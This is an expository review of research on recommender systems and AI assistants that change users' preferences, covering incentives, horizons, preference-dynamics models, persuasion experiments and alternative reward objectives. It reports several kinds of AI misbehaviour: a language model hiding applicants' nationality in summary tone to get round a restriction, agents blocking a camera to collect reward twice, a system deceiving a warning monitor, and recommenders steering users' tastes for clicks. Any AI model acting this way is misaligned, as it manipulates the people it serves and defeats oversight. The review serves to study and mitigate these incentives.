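Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. If there are more learners than steps between PBT selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection, so cooperating improves a rival's score instead of the learner's own.

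This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners in most versions of the game. The exception was a population of ten with $T = 1$, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning run ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

In the news service, however, swapping had no significant effect on the drift under PBT. Without PBT, swapping mainly made learning harder. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the audiences in different copies diverge and a good recommendation in one copy may be a bad one in another. This is a serious limitation, since real users also differ from each other.

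### Retraining can do the planning

A similar effect can occur without a population of learners. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system YouTube used in 2016 that selected videos by predicted watch time for the whole session. Choosing the video with the highest prediction is a short-sighted rule, but the prediction depends on what the system will recommend later in the session. When the company retrains the predictor on data from the deployed system, the predictions reflect the system's latest behaviour.

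In an invented example, an app shows two posts per session and predicts total clicks. A political first post gets 0.4 clicks on average and leaves the user stirred up, while an apolitical one gets 0.5 and leaves her calm. If the second post is political, a stirred-up user clicks on it with probability 0.7 and a calm user with probability 0.3. If it is apolitical, both click with probability 0.5.

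The first version of the app picks the opening post at random and makes the second one political a tenth of the time. In its data, political openings lead to 0.92 clicks per session and apolitical ones to 0.98. The retrained app therefore opens with apolitical posts, apart from a few random trials. It has also learned to show a second political post to anyone who has just seen one. In the new data, political openings lead to $0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1$ clicks and apolitical ones to $0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$. After the next retraining, the app opens with political posts, which get 0.1 fewer clicks on the first post but stir users up so that they click more on the second.

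Neither version of the app planned ahead. Retraining estimated the value of the current policy, and choosing the action with the highest estimate improved that policy. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeating these two steps is a standard reinforcement-learning procedure, which converges to the best long-term policy if the estimates are accurate enough. They suggest treating the longest horizon in a system's metrics as its effective horizon. By this rule, a system that predicts only the next click stays short-sighted after retraining, but one that predicts whether users will still be subscribers next year does not.

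The equivalence is only approximate for real recommenders. Long-term outcomes are hard to predict, users and content change between retrainings, and many platforms filter or reorder results to add variety. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied how much these factors reduce a system's ability to influence people.

### Influence that needs no later reward

Influencing the user can raise even a truly myopic system's reward if the effect comes within a single step, as with clickbait. In the one-decision example used to define the instrumental control incentive, a political post stirred the user up before she decided whether to click. In the diagram by Kasirzadeh and Evans, by contrast, a post changes the user's interests too late to affect the click on that post. So whether a one-step objective removes the incentive depends on when the platform measures the reward. A user clicks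 on a headline before reading the article, but a long video may change the viewer's mind while watch time is still accumulating.

Chatbots are another example. Carroll and colleagues describe training on human ratings as a form of myopic optimisation, in which the model can win approval for a reply by tailoring it to the user's beliefs. This can produce sycophancy, where the model says what the user wants to hear.

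A myopic recommender can also change its users without an incentive to. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studied users whose interest in an item rises when they click on it and falls when they see it and don't click. A user with interest $\mu$ clicks with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. At $\mu = 1$ this is 0.73, so if each showing moves her interest up or down by 0.01, it rises by about 0.0046 on average. At $\mu = -1$ it falls by the same amount. A small initial liking or dislike therefore tends to grow.

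Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item "strongly degenerate" if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting point and never comes back. They prove that, under some technical conditions, this happens if the system keeps showing the item and strong interest and strong dislike both always tend to grow by at least a fixed amount. In practice, the user ends up clicking on the item almost always or almost never.

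In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a greedy recommender that knew the user's current interests and always showed her five favourites quickly narrowed those interests. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement by picking the items with the fastest-growing appeal narrowed them even faster. Short-sightedness therefore slowed the narrowing in this model but didn't stop it. Two algorithms that sometimes try less certain items narrowed interests more slowly, and random recommendations did so most slowly, although even these eventually led to extreme interests. Jiang and colleagues recommend continual exploration and a steady supply of new items, so that the system can limit how often anyone sees the same thing.

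*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) analyses a bandit algorithm that assumes users' tastes are fixed, when in fact they move towards what it recommends. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns what users like. But the more it favours items that already look successful over trying others, the more it can polarise users. This polarisation is a side effect, because the algorithm doesn't take its effect on users into account. As Krueger and colleagues note, removing an incentive to change preferences is different from creating an incentive to preserve them.

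### Adding foresight through approval

A one-step objective can also make a system much less useful. In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar and colleagues try to avoid this by having an overseer judge the future consequences of each action. The agent picks the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this judgement without observing what the action actually leads to.

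According to their theorem, such an agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, unlike one trained on the sum of its rewards. It still has an incentive to control the current state and the approval itself, for instance by making a bad action look promising. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent can still take the first step of a harmful plan if that step happens to score well by itself.

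In one experiment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

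The protection failed when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the summary's approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because this led the fixed copy to the profitable decision.

The main drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first thought was a blunder. MONA would find the best policy if the overseer's approval were perfect, but no real overseer can provide that.

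*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) measured this drawback in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. In the original data, agents given ordinary training cheated this way 91.5% of the time. Agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned approval model, the agent also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might close much of the gap.

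Farquhar and colleagues describe the content-recommendation example in *Agent Incentives* as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment, but neither they nor Heath tested a recommender. In a version of the news app where an editor provides the approval, MONA would remove the app's reward for creating a taste for sensational news, but the app would still be rewarded for serving that taste if the reader acquired it elsewhere. At first, a dry story gets 0.2 more clicks than a sensational one, so the app shows a sensational story only if the editor's approval favours it by more than 0.2. Once the reader has acquired the taste, a sensational story gets 0.3 more clicks than a dry one, so the editor's approval has to favour the dry story by more than 0.3 for the app to show it.

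An editor could not rate every story for every reader, so the company would need a model to predict the editor's approval. The obvious training data would be records of which recommendations kept people coming back, but approval based on those records would again reward the app for changing its readers. Even if the approval did not depend on those records, the company could bring that reward back by A/B testing several versions of the app.

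## Which assumptions about users does the result depend on?

In every version of the news app so far, a handful of sensational stories changes the reader's taste, the change makes her click more, and her new taste does not fade. If any of these assumptions is false, the app may gain nothing by changing her, regardless of its horizon or how the company trains it.

Tampering increases the agent's total reward only if recommendations change the user's state, if some reachable state yields more reward than the current one, and if the change lasts long enough to make up for the reward lost in causing it. The agent must also be able to tell which users to influence, unless influencing everyone increases reward on average. The first two conditions hold by design in the 30-step simulation of political readers and the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues. The other two get less attention, although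 the incentive can disappear if either fails.

### How long must a change last?

Suppose that a push, such as showing a reader a post she dislikes, loses the agent $C$ units of reward now and adds $g$ to the reward at the next step. The gain then shrinks by a factor $\rho$ at each further step, so $\rho = 1$ means that the change is permanent. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the later gains are worth

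$$\gamma g + \gamma^2 \rho g + \gamma^3 \rho^2 g + \dots = \frac{\gamma g}{1 - \gamma\rho}.$$

The push pays when this sum exceeds $C$, or equivalently when $\gamma$ exceeds $C/(g + \rho C)$.

In the earlier calculation about horizons, showing the strong-left reader one opposing post loses 0.3 clicks at that step and adds 0.04 to each later step. The table shows what happens if that gain fades.

| $\rho$ | Steps until the gain halves | Discount factor needed | Later steps needed without discounting |
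|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never halves | Above 0.88 | 8 |
| 0.95 | About 14 | Above 0.92 | 10 |
| 0.9 | About 7 | Above 0.97 | 14 |
| 0.8 | About 3 | None is enough | No number is enough |

With $\rho = 0.8$, the later gains total $0.04/(1 - 0.8) = 0.2$ clicks, which is less than the 0.3 the agent gave up. Repeating the push doesn't help, because five opposing posts in a row lose 1.5 clicks and bring back only about 0.8. For this reader, no horizon is long enough to recover the lost clicks unless $\rho$ is above about 0.87, so that the gain takes about five steps or more to halve.

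The long-horizon theorem by Carroll and colleagues does not cover changes that fade, because it assumes that a changed user can never change back. When a change fades, the gain from a single push is limited, and extending the horizon past the point where the change has faded adds almost nothing to that gain.

A system can still benefit from a change that fades if it can renew the change while giving up little. The conspiracy theories that keep Bob in his new state are also what he wants there, so the system gives up nothing by renewing the change. In the political simulation, the posts that polarise a reader are ones she rarely clicks on, so if her polarisation faded, the system would lose clicks each time it polarised her again.

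### Six ways for tastes to change

The result therefore depends heavily on what happens to a new taste while the agent is serving it. Researchers have proposed rules that differ widely on this.

| Rule | Effect of a recommendation | What happens to a new taste while the agent serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Backlash | Opposing posts strengthen the user's attachment to her own side | It stays the same |
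| Exposure | Taste moves towards whatever the user sees | It grows |
| Selective attraction | Taste moves towards liked items and away from disliked ones | It grows |
| Surprise | Taste moves towards items that are better than expected and away from those that are worse | It grows until expectations catch up, then may collapse |
| Satiation | Repetition reduces interest | It shrinks |
| Adaptation | None, because taste drifts back to a baseline | It shrinks |

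Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that such rules should come from experimental psychology. One of their examples is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. They describe both the user's taste $\pi$ and the recommended item $v$ as lists of numbers, and update the taste by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + a\,(v_t - \pi_t),$$

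where $a$ is between 0 and 1. To get the user's rating of an item, we multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. In simulations, users who kept getting the same item, or always got the item with the highest predicted rating, ended up with a taste that matched a single item.

Whether an agent gains from this depends on the items. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader's taste is (1, 0), a dry story is (1, 0) and a sensational story is (0, 2). Dry stories get a rating of 1 every time. With $a = 0.1$, the sensational story gets 0 at first, then 0.4, 0.76 and 1.08. After seven showings its ratings total 7.1, compared with 7 for dry stories, and each new rating is higher than the last, rising toward 4. If the sensational story were (0, 1) instead, its rating would never reach 1, so its total would never catch up. In this example, the agent has an incentive to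 convert the reader only because she rates sensational stories higher than dry ones once she is used to them.

Curmei and colleagues also designed a recommender that exploits the effect of exposure by keeping users' tastes changing. It recommends only items that lie in the direction the user's taste has just moved. It achieved more engagement and more varied consumption than a standard rule that trades off the two optimally when tastes are fixed. So a company that monitored only engagement and variety could mistake constant steering of users' tastes for an improvement.

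The evidence for the mere exposure effect is extensive, but much of it comes from meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. In a study closer to recommendation, participants repeatedly saw pictures of fictitious products in various proportions. Each additional exposure raised the attractiveness rating of those proportions by about 0.2 on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity.

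### When nearly any liked item will do

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study users who move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. They represent tastes and items as arrows of length 1. The user's affinity for an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After the user with taste $p$ sees item $q$, her taste becomes

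$$p + \eta\,(p \cdot q)\,q,$$

rescaled to length 1, where $p \cdot q$ is her affinity for the item and $\eta$ sets the speed of change.

They prove that repeating any item the user likes at all keeps the total shortfall from a perfect score below a constant, however long the service runs. With $\eta = 0.1$, an item with an initial affinity of 0.9 falls short by about 0.6 in total, and one that starts at 0.5 by about 4.5. In both cases, the user's taste ends up matching the item.

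In Dean and Morgenstern's model, if a user's favourite item starts at 0.9, no plan to steer her elsewhere can gain more than 0.6 over repeating that favourite, even with an unlimited horizon. Her taste still changes, and people with similar tastes converge on the same item, but the agent can gain little by choosing the direction of that change. In the theorem by Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, the gain from influence grows with every added step.

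Their rule also includes a kind of backlash, because a user who dislikes an item moves away from it. However, reversing the item's arrow changes two signs in the formula, and they cancel out. A post from the other side therefore has exactly the same effect on the reader's taste as its mirror image from her own side, which she would enjoy. If such mirror-image posts were available, an agent would have no reason to sacrifice reward in the polarising phase that Kasirzadeh and Evans found. Their agent needed that phase because posts from a reader's own side have no effect on her taste in their simulation.

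The bound on how much the agent can gain by steering users depends on the assumption that every item has the same length. That assumption rules out the sensational story that gets a rating of 4 from a reader who has grown used to it. It also rules out the possibility that some tastes are worth much more to the agent than others.

### Boredom, surprise and drifting back

Dean and Morgenstern point out that boredom works against the self-reinforcement in their model. Suppose that a reader clicks on her favourite topic with probability 0.2 if the last story was on the same topic, 0.5 if she has had one other story since, and 0.8 if she has had at least two. She clicks on anything else with probability 0.4. A myopic agent shows the favourite every second story and averages 0.45 clicks per story. An agent that plans ahead shows it every third story and averages 0.53, because it gives her interest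 time to recover. Repeating a topic to build a new interest would be counterproductive, because the repetition would also bore her.

Curmei and colleagues model surprise by comparing each rating with a weighted average of earlier ones. When their simulated recommender always chose the item with the highest predicted rating, users grew fonder of one kind of item until their expectations caught up. A slightly disappointing rating then started a decline, and users lost almost all interest in everything until something else surprised them. An agent that planned ahead could presumably gain by keeping expectations low. But Curmei and colleagues found no such cycles of rising and falling interest in the psychological research they reviewed, and they acknowledge that a flaw in their formula may explain the simulated ones.

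Their third rule covers hedonic adaptation, in which people return to a baseline after a change. At each step, a fraction $\rho$ of the distance from the baseline remains. Their simulations used $\rho = 0.99$. At that value, the recommender would benefit from pushing the strong-left reader at any discount factor above 0.89, almost the same threshold as for a permanent change.

That value of $\rho$ was an illustration, and the cited experiments don't provide a measured one. They measure how quickly people tire of a particular thing, whereas $\rho$ is how quickly someone with a new taste goes back to the old one. In one experiment, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. In another, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days.

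If adaptation pulls the reader who starts at (1, 0) back towards that baseline at rate $h$ while exposure changes her taste, her rating of the (0, 2) story settles at $4a/(a+h)$ instead of 4. This is above the dry story's rating of 1 only if $h < 3a$. So an app that shows only the sensational story never comes out ahead if adaptation is more than three times as strong as exposure.

Curmei and colleagues criticise several earlier models on psychological grounds. They object that the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues borrowed a theory of how people choose their preferences without discussing whether it applies to recommenders. They also find it implausible that interests can grow without limit, as in the model by Jiang and colleagues. But Curmei and colleagues did not test their own rules against data from a recommender either.

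### Which users are worth pushing?

If only a share $f$ of users respond to a push, and the agent can't tell who they are, the average gain is $f$ times as large while every push still loses $C$. With the strong-left reader's numbers and a discount factor of 0.99, a successful push brings in 3.96 clicks if the change is permanent, so the agent gains from pushing everybody when more than about 8% of users respond. If $\rho = 0.9$, a successful push brings in only 0.36 clicks, and more than 83% have to respond. Below that share, the agent gains only if it can target users who are more likely to respond.

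A push may also drive users away. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a user who ends the session after a single disliked item, so $C$ would include all the clicks the user would otherwise have made.

### Users who plan ahead too

The rules so far treat users as passive, but a user who knows that her clicks shape her feed may hold some back. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose deliberate side decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive side determines how long they stay. The algorithm responds to users' behaviour in whatever way maximises total engagement.

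Suppose tempting items hold a user's attention for ten minutes on average, while the items she values more hold it for four. If she opens everything, the algorithm will serve her the tempting ones. To make the valued items yield more minutes per recommendation, she has to open fewer than four in ten of the tempting ones. Each time she skips one, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Her task is harder when other users really do prefer the tempting items, because the algorithm first has to distinguish her from them.

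Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm, while the algorithm effectively steers the rest, so more foresight helps the user. The critical horizon can be long, but it becomes much shorter if users can send a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest.

The reader who has acquired a taste for sensational news could use the same strategy. She now clicks on eight in ten sensational stories and five in ten dry ones. If she would still rather have a dry feed, she can skip more than three in eight of the sensational stories she feels like opening. Her click rate on sensational stories then falls below five in ten, and the app no longer gains by showing them. But Shirali assumes that a user's interests stay fixed during a session. If the stories change what she wants on reflection,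 as well as what tempts her, she has no reason to resist.

### Does seeing the other side provoke people?

Kasirzadeh and Evans based their backlash rule, which they call a significant simplification, on work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, including the 2018 paper *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*.

The rule goes well beyond that research. The research is about political polarisation, while the rule is about clicks, and people can harden their opinions without reading more from their own side. The rule also assumes that every post has an effect, that the effects multiply, and that every partisan reacts in the same direction.

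Experiments with chatbots suggest that backlash is a poor general assumption. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes trials in which voters talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. In the American trials, the chatbot moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. It was particularly effective with opposition voters, such as Trump supporters who came to view Harris more favourably. Under the backlash rule, they would have come to view her less favourably.

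These trials don't rule out backlash on social media, because a chatbot can answer a person's objections, while a post in a feed may insult her. But if opposing posts soften partisans, showing a left-wing reader right-wing posts would reduce her later clicks on left-wing ones, and the incentive in the political simulation would reverse. An agent that earned more reward from partisans would gain by keeping opposing posts away from her and preserving her existing opinions.

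*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about persistence. In the study, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the model argued either for or against it. The model could substantially raise or lower belief, and corrections the researchers supplied later reversed the increases. So a change of this kind is not permanent in the sense the theorem requires. But a recommender that gained from the belief would have no reason to correct it, so how long a change lasts may depend partly on the recommender.

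### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Tampering by a recommender would probably be slow and covert, unlike an open debate with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

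Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to such conversations, probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

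If a news feed had an equally weak effect, tampering would rarely gain more clicks than it lost. Suppose a feed shows a user one opposing post a day for eight weeks, losing 0.3 clicks each time, and this permanently raises her chance of clicking on other items by one percentage point. The feed would then have to show her another 1,680 items to recover the 16.8 lost clicks.

A feed might be more persuasive than this chatbot, though. It chooses which topics come up, while the chatbot had to wait for the user to get to the policy. The chatbot also followed a fixed instruction to argue, whereas a recommender trained on engagement can learn by trial and error what persuades each kind of user. The experiment measured only opinions about a policy, so it doesn't show how many clicks a recommender would gain by changing them.

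The average may also hide large differences between people. A shift of one percentage point could mean that one person in twenty moved by twenty points and nobody else moved. An agent that could identify those people and push only them would recover its 16.8 clicks after 84 items.

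## Does the result depend on how reward is defined?

The number of clicks a changed user produces matters only if the agent is rewarded for clicks. Companies can also reward recommenders for watch time, returning users, or answers to satisfaction surveys. All of these signals come from a person the agent may already have changed. A designer therefore has to choose both what to measure and whether to go by the user's judgement before or after the change.

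### Changing the signal

If the reward is watch time instead of clicks, the graph still admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI), because posts affect the user's state and her state affects how long she watches. Ward, Everitt and colleagues make this point about likes in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. People read a post before deciding whether to like it, so a system can get likes by making them more emotional, even if it interacts with each person only once. A second AI system that warns the user about manipulation would make this harder, but the causal path would remain, and the first system would now have an incentive to deceive the second system too.

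Changing the reward signal can change the size and direction of the incentive. Suppose the news reader spends four minutes on each dry story she clicks on and three on each sensational one. Each dry story shown then brings in 2 minutes on average, while each sensational one brings in 0.9 before her taste changes and 2.4 afterwards. An app rewarded for minutes needs nineteen stories to come out ahead by changing her, while an app rewarded for clicks needs nine. If she spends only two minutes on a sensational story, the app rewarded for minutes never comes out ahead. If, in that case, the new taste also made her give up on dry stories after a minute, the app would gain by protecting her old taste.

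Reported satisfaction has the same problem, though it seems closer to what users want. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' paper on dynamic-reward MDPs (DR-MDPs), a woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but is truly satisfied, so her honest survey answers would give the assistant the top score. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) also warns that a persuasive assistant may satisfy a user while reducing her autonomy, and argues that the present user's preferences can't be the whole objective.

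### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in which version of the user scores what happens. $R_\theta(t)$ is the score a user in state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$. All sums below are expected values over the horizon. The last column applies each objective to the thirty-story news app, using clicks as the score and assuming the reader's taste would have stayed the same without the app.

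| Objective | What the agent maximises | Reason for choosing it | What the news app shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | Sensational stories |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Sensational stories |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Changed preferences can't raise a score that ignores them | Dry stories |
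| Natural-shift reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | People change anyway, and the scoring should keep up | Dry stories |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that leave the natural evolution of $\theta$ unchanged | It forbids influence outright | Dry stories |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the current step only | There is no later reward to work towards | Dry stories |
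| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | One version of the person knows best | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | No single sum, because every version of the user must find the policy at least as good as inaction | No version of the person should lose out | Depends on what counts as inaction |

The incentive to influence users is even stronger under final reward than under real-time reward. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist increases total real-time reward only if the horizon is at least three steps, but it increases final reward even with a horizon of one step, because Bob gives the first theory 100 points once he is converted.

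Maximizing real-time reward can also go against the wishes of every version of the user. In another example from the paper, a person in her original state gives 5 points to a step when the system leaves her alone and 0 to a step when it influences her. In her influenced state, she gives 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. Leaving her alone for ten steps earns 50 points, but influencing her for nine steps and stopping on the tenth earns 185, because she scores everything higher once she has changed.

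One could defend real-time reward by saying that if the scores are right, she really is better off. That follows only if scores can be added up over time and a point means the same to both versions of her. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. They also consider the suggestion that if Bob truly dreaded conversion, he would give it a score low enough to outweigh all the later gains. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither version would ever have a reason to stop. The defence is weaker still for a recommender, since there is little reason to think a click measures the same amount of well-being before and after a change of taste.

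### The reluctant poet

If later versions of the user are unreliable judges, we could score everything by her initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues test this idea on an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he will hate being a poet once he becomes one.

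In the paper, the unhappy Derek gives −10 points to each step he spends as a poet. Suppose that the ambitious Derek gives each of those steps 10 points, and that both give 0 to any other step. If the assistant urges Derek on for all ten of its steps, he spends one step getting started and nine as a poet.

This plan scores 90 points under Derek's initial preferences, and leaving him alone scores 0. The plan scores −90 under the preferences he has at each step. An assistant that maximises initial reward will therefore make him a poet and keep him one. It would do so even if he rated each step −1,000 at the time, because his later preferences don't count towards initial reward. Maximising final reward doesn't help him either. If giving up poetry restores his ambition, the assistant can urge him on for nine steps and let him quit on the tenth. The plan then scores 90 points under his final preferences.

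Under initial reward, the change in Derek's preferences is a side effect, as with the app paid per display. This isn't user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, even though Derek is just as miserable.

The same thing can happen to a recommender's users. If the reader who loses trust after seeing clickbait kept her initial preferences, she would click on 24 of 30 clickbait headlines, compared with 15 of 30 ordinary ones. Initial reward therefore favours showing her the clickbait, even though it destroys her trust and she would actually click on fewer than four of those headlines.

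### Lock-in

Scoring by initial preferences can also trap people in them, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, an agent maximising initial reward keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again. Asking him about his preferences again from time to time may not help, because by then he will say he wants more conspiracy theories.

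An agent may even gain by preventing change if the person's choices affect the score. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player at first cares only about delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy adding onions once she has done it. A robot partner maximising initial reward would have an incentive to stop her from using her first onion, even when using it would improve the team's score, because she might afterwards prefer adding onions to delivering soups.

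Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model lock-in among people who all have personal AI assistants. At each step, the assistant moves its picture of the user's values a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards her current values. It also pulls her values towards that picture with strength $\alpha$, while she adapts to her circumstances at rate $w$. Suppose those circumstances drift by $v$ per step. If we leave out random changes and the influence of friends, the rules imply that her values end up trailing her circumstances by

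$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With $w = 0.1$ and no assistant, she is ten steps' worth of drift behind. An assistant with $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ doubles this lag to twenty. If the assistant learns about her five times as fast, the lag falls to twelve but doesn't disappear. She may not notice the lag, because in this model her trust depends on how well the assistant matches her, not on how well either of them fits the world.

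In the model, each set of circumstances has a best set of values, so lagging is harmful by definition. Someone who resists a bad social trend would also count as lagging, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be a moral necessity.

Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid lock-in by scoring each step with the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system shows him one more theory and then stops, because he would have recovered after one step without it. But this objective doesn't help Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left alone. It also doesn't reward the system for helping people improve faster than they would have alone.

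With privileged reward, the designer can pick a better judge, such as the person as they would be if fully informed and unbiased. But someone has to decide which version that is, and it may be one that nobody can ever reach or consult. Even if the judge is well chosen, the person may not come to resemble it. For example, if we privilege the ambitious Derek, the agent still turns him into the unhappy one.

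### Forbidding or limiting influence

Constrained real-time reward rules out unwanted influence by construction, but in most of the paper's examples it also prevents the agent from acting at all. For example, it would stop a personal trainer from energising anyone who wouldn't have become energised anyway. Under myopic reward, which is less strict, the agent leaves Bob alone if he is in his natural state, but keeps showing him conspiracy theories if he already wants them. It also still favours clickbait.

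ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows influence that no version of the person would object to. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total score of policy $\pi$ when the user in state $\theta$ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the user without being worse for another. The agent can apply this rule without comparing one version's points with another's. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career.

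When the versions disagree about whether the system's help is an improvement, any one of them can block it, so Bob, Derek and the tired user of the personal trainer all get no help. Inaction always passes ParetoUD's first test, but it fails the second whenever every version would accept something better, as in Taylor's case. Kanwal and Tran are therefore not quite right to object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Their practical worry that following the rule would often mean doing nothing is still valid, and Carroll and colleagues share it.

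ParetoUD isn't always cautious, however. If the news app shows $k$ sensational stories out of thirty, the result scores $15 - 0.2k$ clicks under the reader's original taste and $15 + 0.3k$ under her new taste. If inaction means an empty screen, which gets no clicks, every value of $k$ is an improvement under both tastes. Every value is also Pareto efficient, so the rule permits an app that shows nothing but sensational stories. The veto can't protect the reader here because clicks can't fall below zero, so even a harmful feed can't score worse than the empty screen. If inaction instead means thirty dry stories, even one sensational story lowers the score under her original taste, and the rule permits only dry reporting.

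### Why the mathematics cannot settle it

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal for every version of the user the system could bring about. Bob's case is ambiguous because his natural self never wants to be shown conspiracy theories, even if he comes to crave them, while his converted self always wants to be shown them.

Most people would side with the natural Bob. Diana, whom an AI trainer can nudge off the couch, has the same scores and transitions as Bob, but many people would side with the energised Diana. Any rule based only on scores and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so no such rule will work if we want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

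The model leaves out facts that may matter, such as whether the new preferences rest on lies, and this limits what the argument proves. Such facts might determine which influence is legitimate, but a designer would have to find them and write them into the model. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for an open-ended service such as social media, where every choice of content may nudge users towards some hobby or political party.

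The problem remains even if we give each person one reward function instead of several. We could make $\theta$ part of the state and let a single reward function depend on it, but we would still have to say what that function is. If it scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, it is real-time reward, with all its problems. If it doesn't, we still have to choose whose preferences to use. Ordinary notation for a combined state also makes it harder to express what the natural Bob thinks about how the converted Bob is treated.

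The paper concludes that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are impractically cautious. It considers only these eight candidates and a handful of small examples, so it does not prove that no good objective exists. The verdicts also depend partly on the researchers' moral judgements, which they acknowledge are open to dispute. They point out that people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and hope AI systems can too. A designer with a narrow product may not need a general answer. For example, initial reward works well for the thirty-story news app as long as sensational stories affect only the reader's taste and not her trust.

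### Influence that people want

Being cautious also has a drawback, because people use some systems, such as tutoring programs and therapy chatbots, in order to change. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose limiting influence rather than forbidding it. Their system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints. It should avoid creating conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values, lead to outcomes the person endorses in retrospect, limit how far and how fast it changes preferences, avoid worsening factual errors, and keep options open when it is unsure what the person wants.

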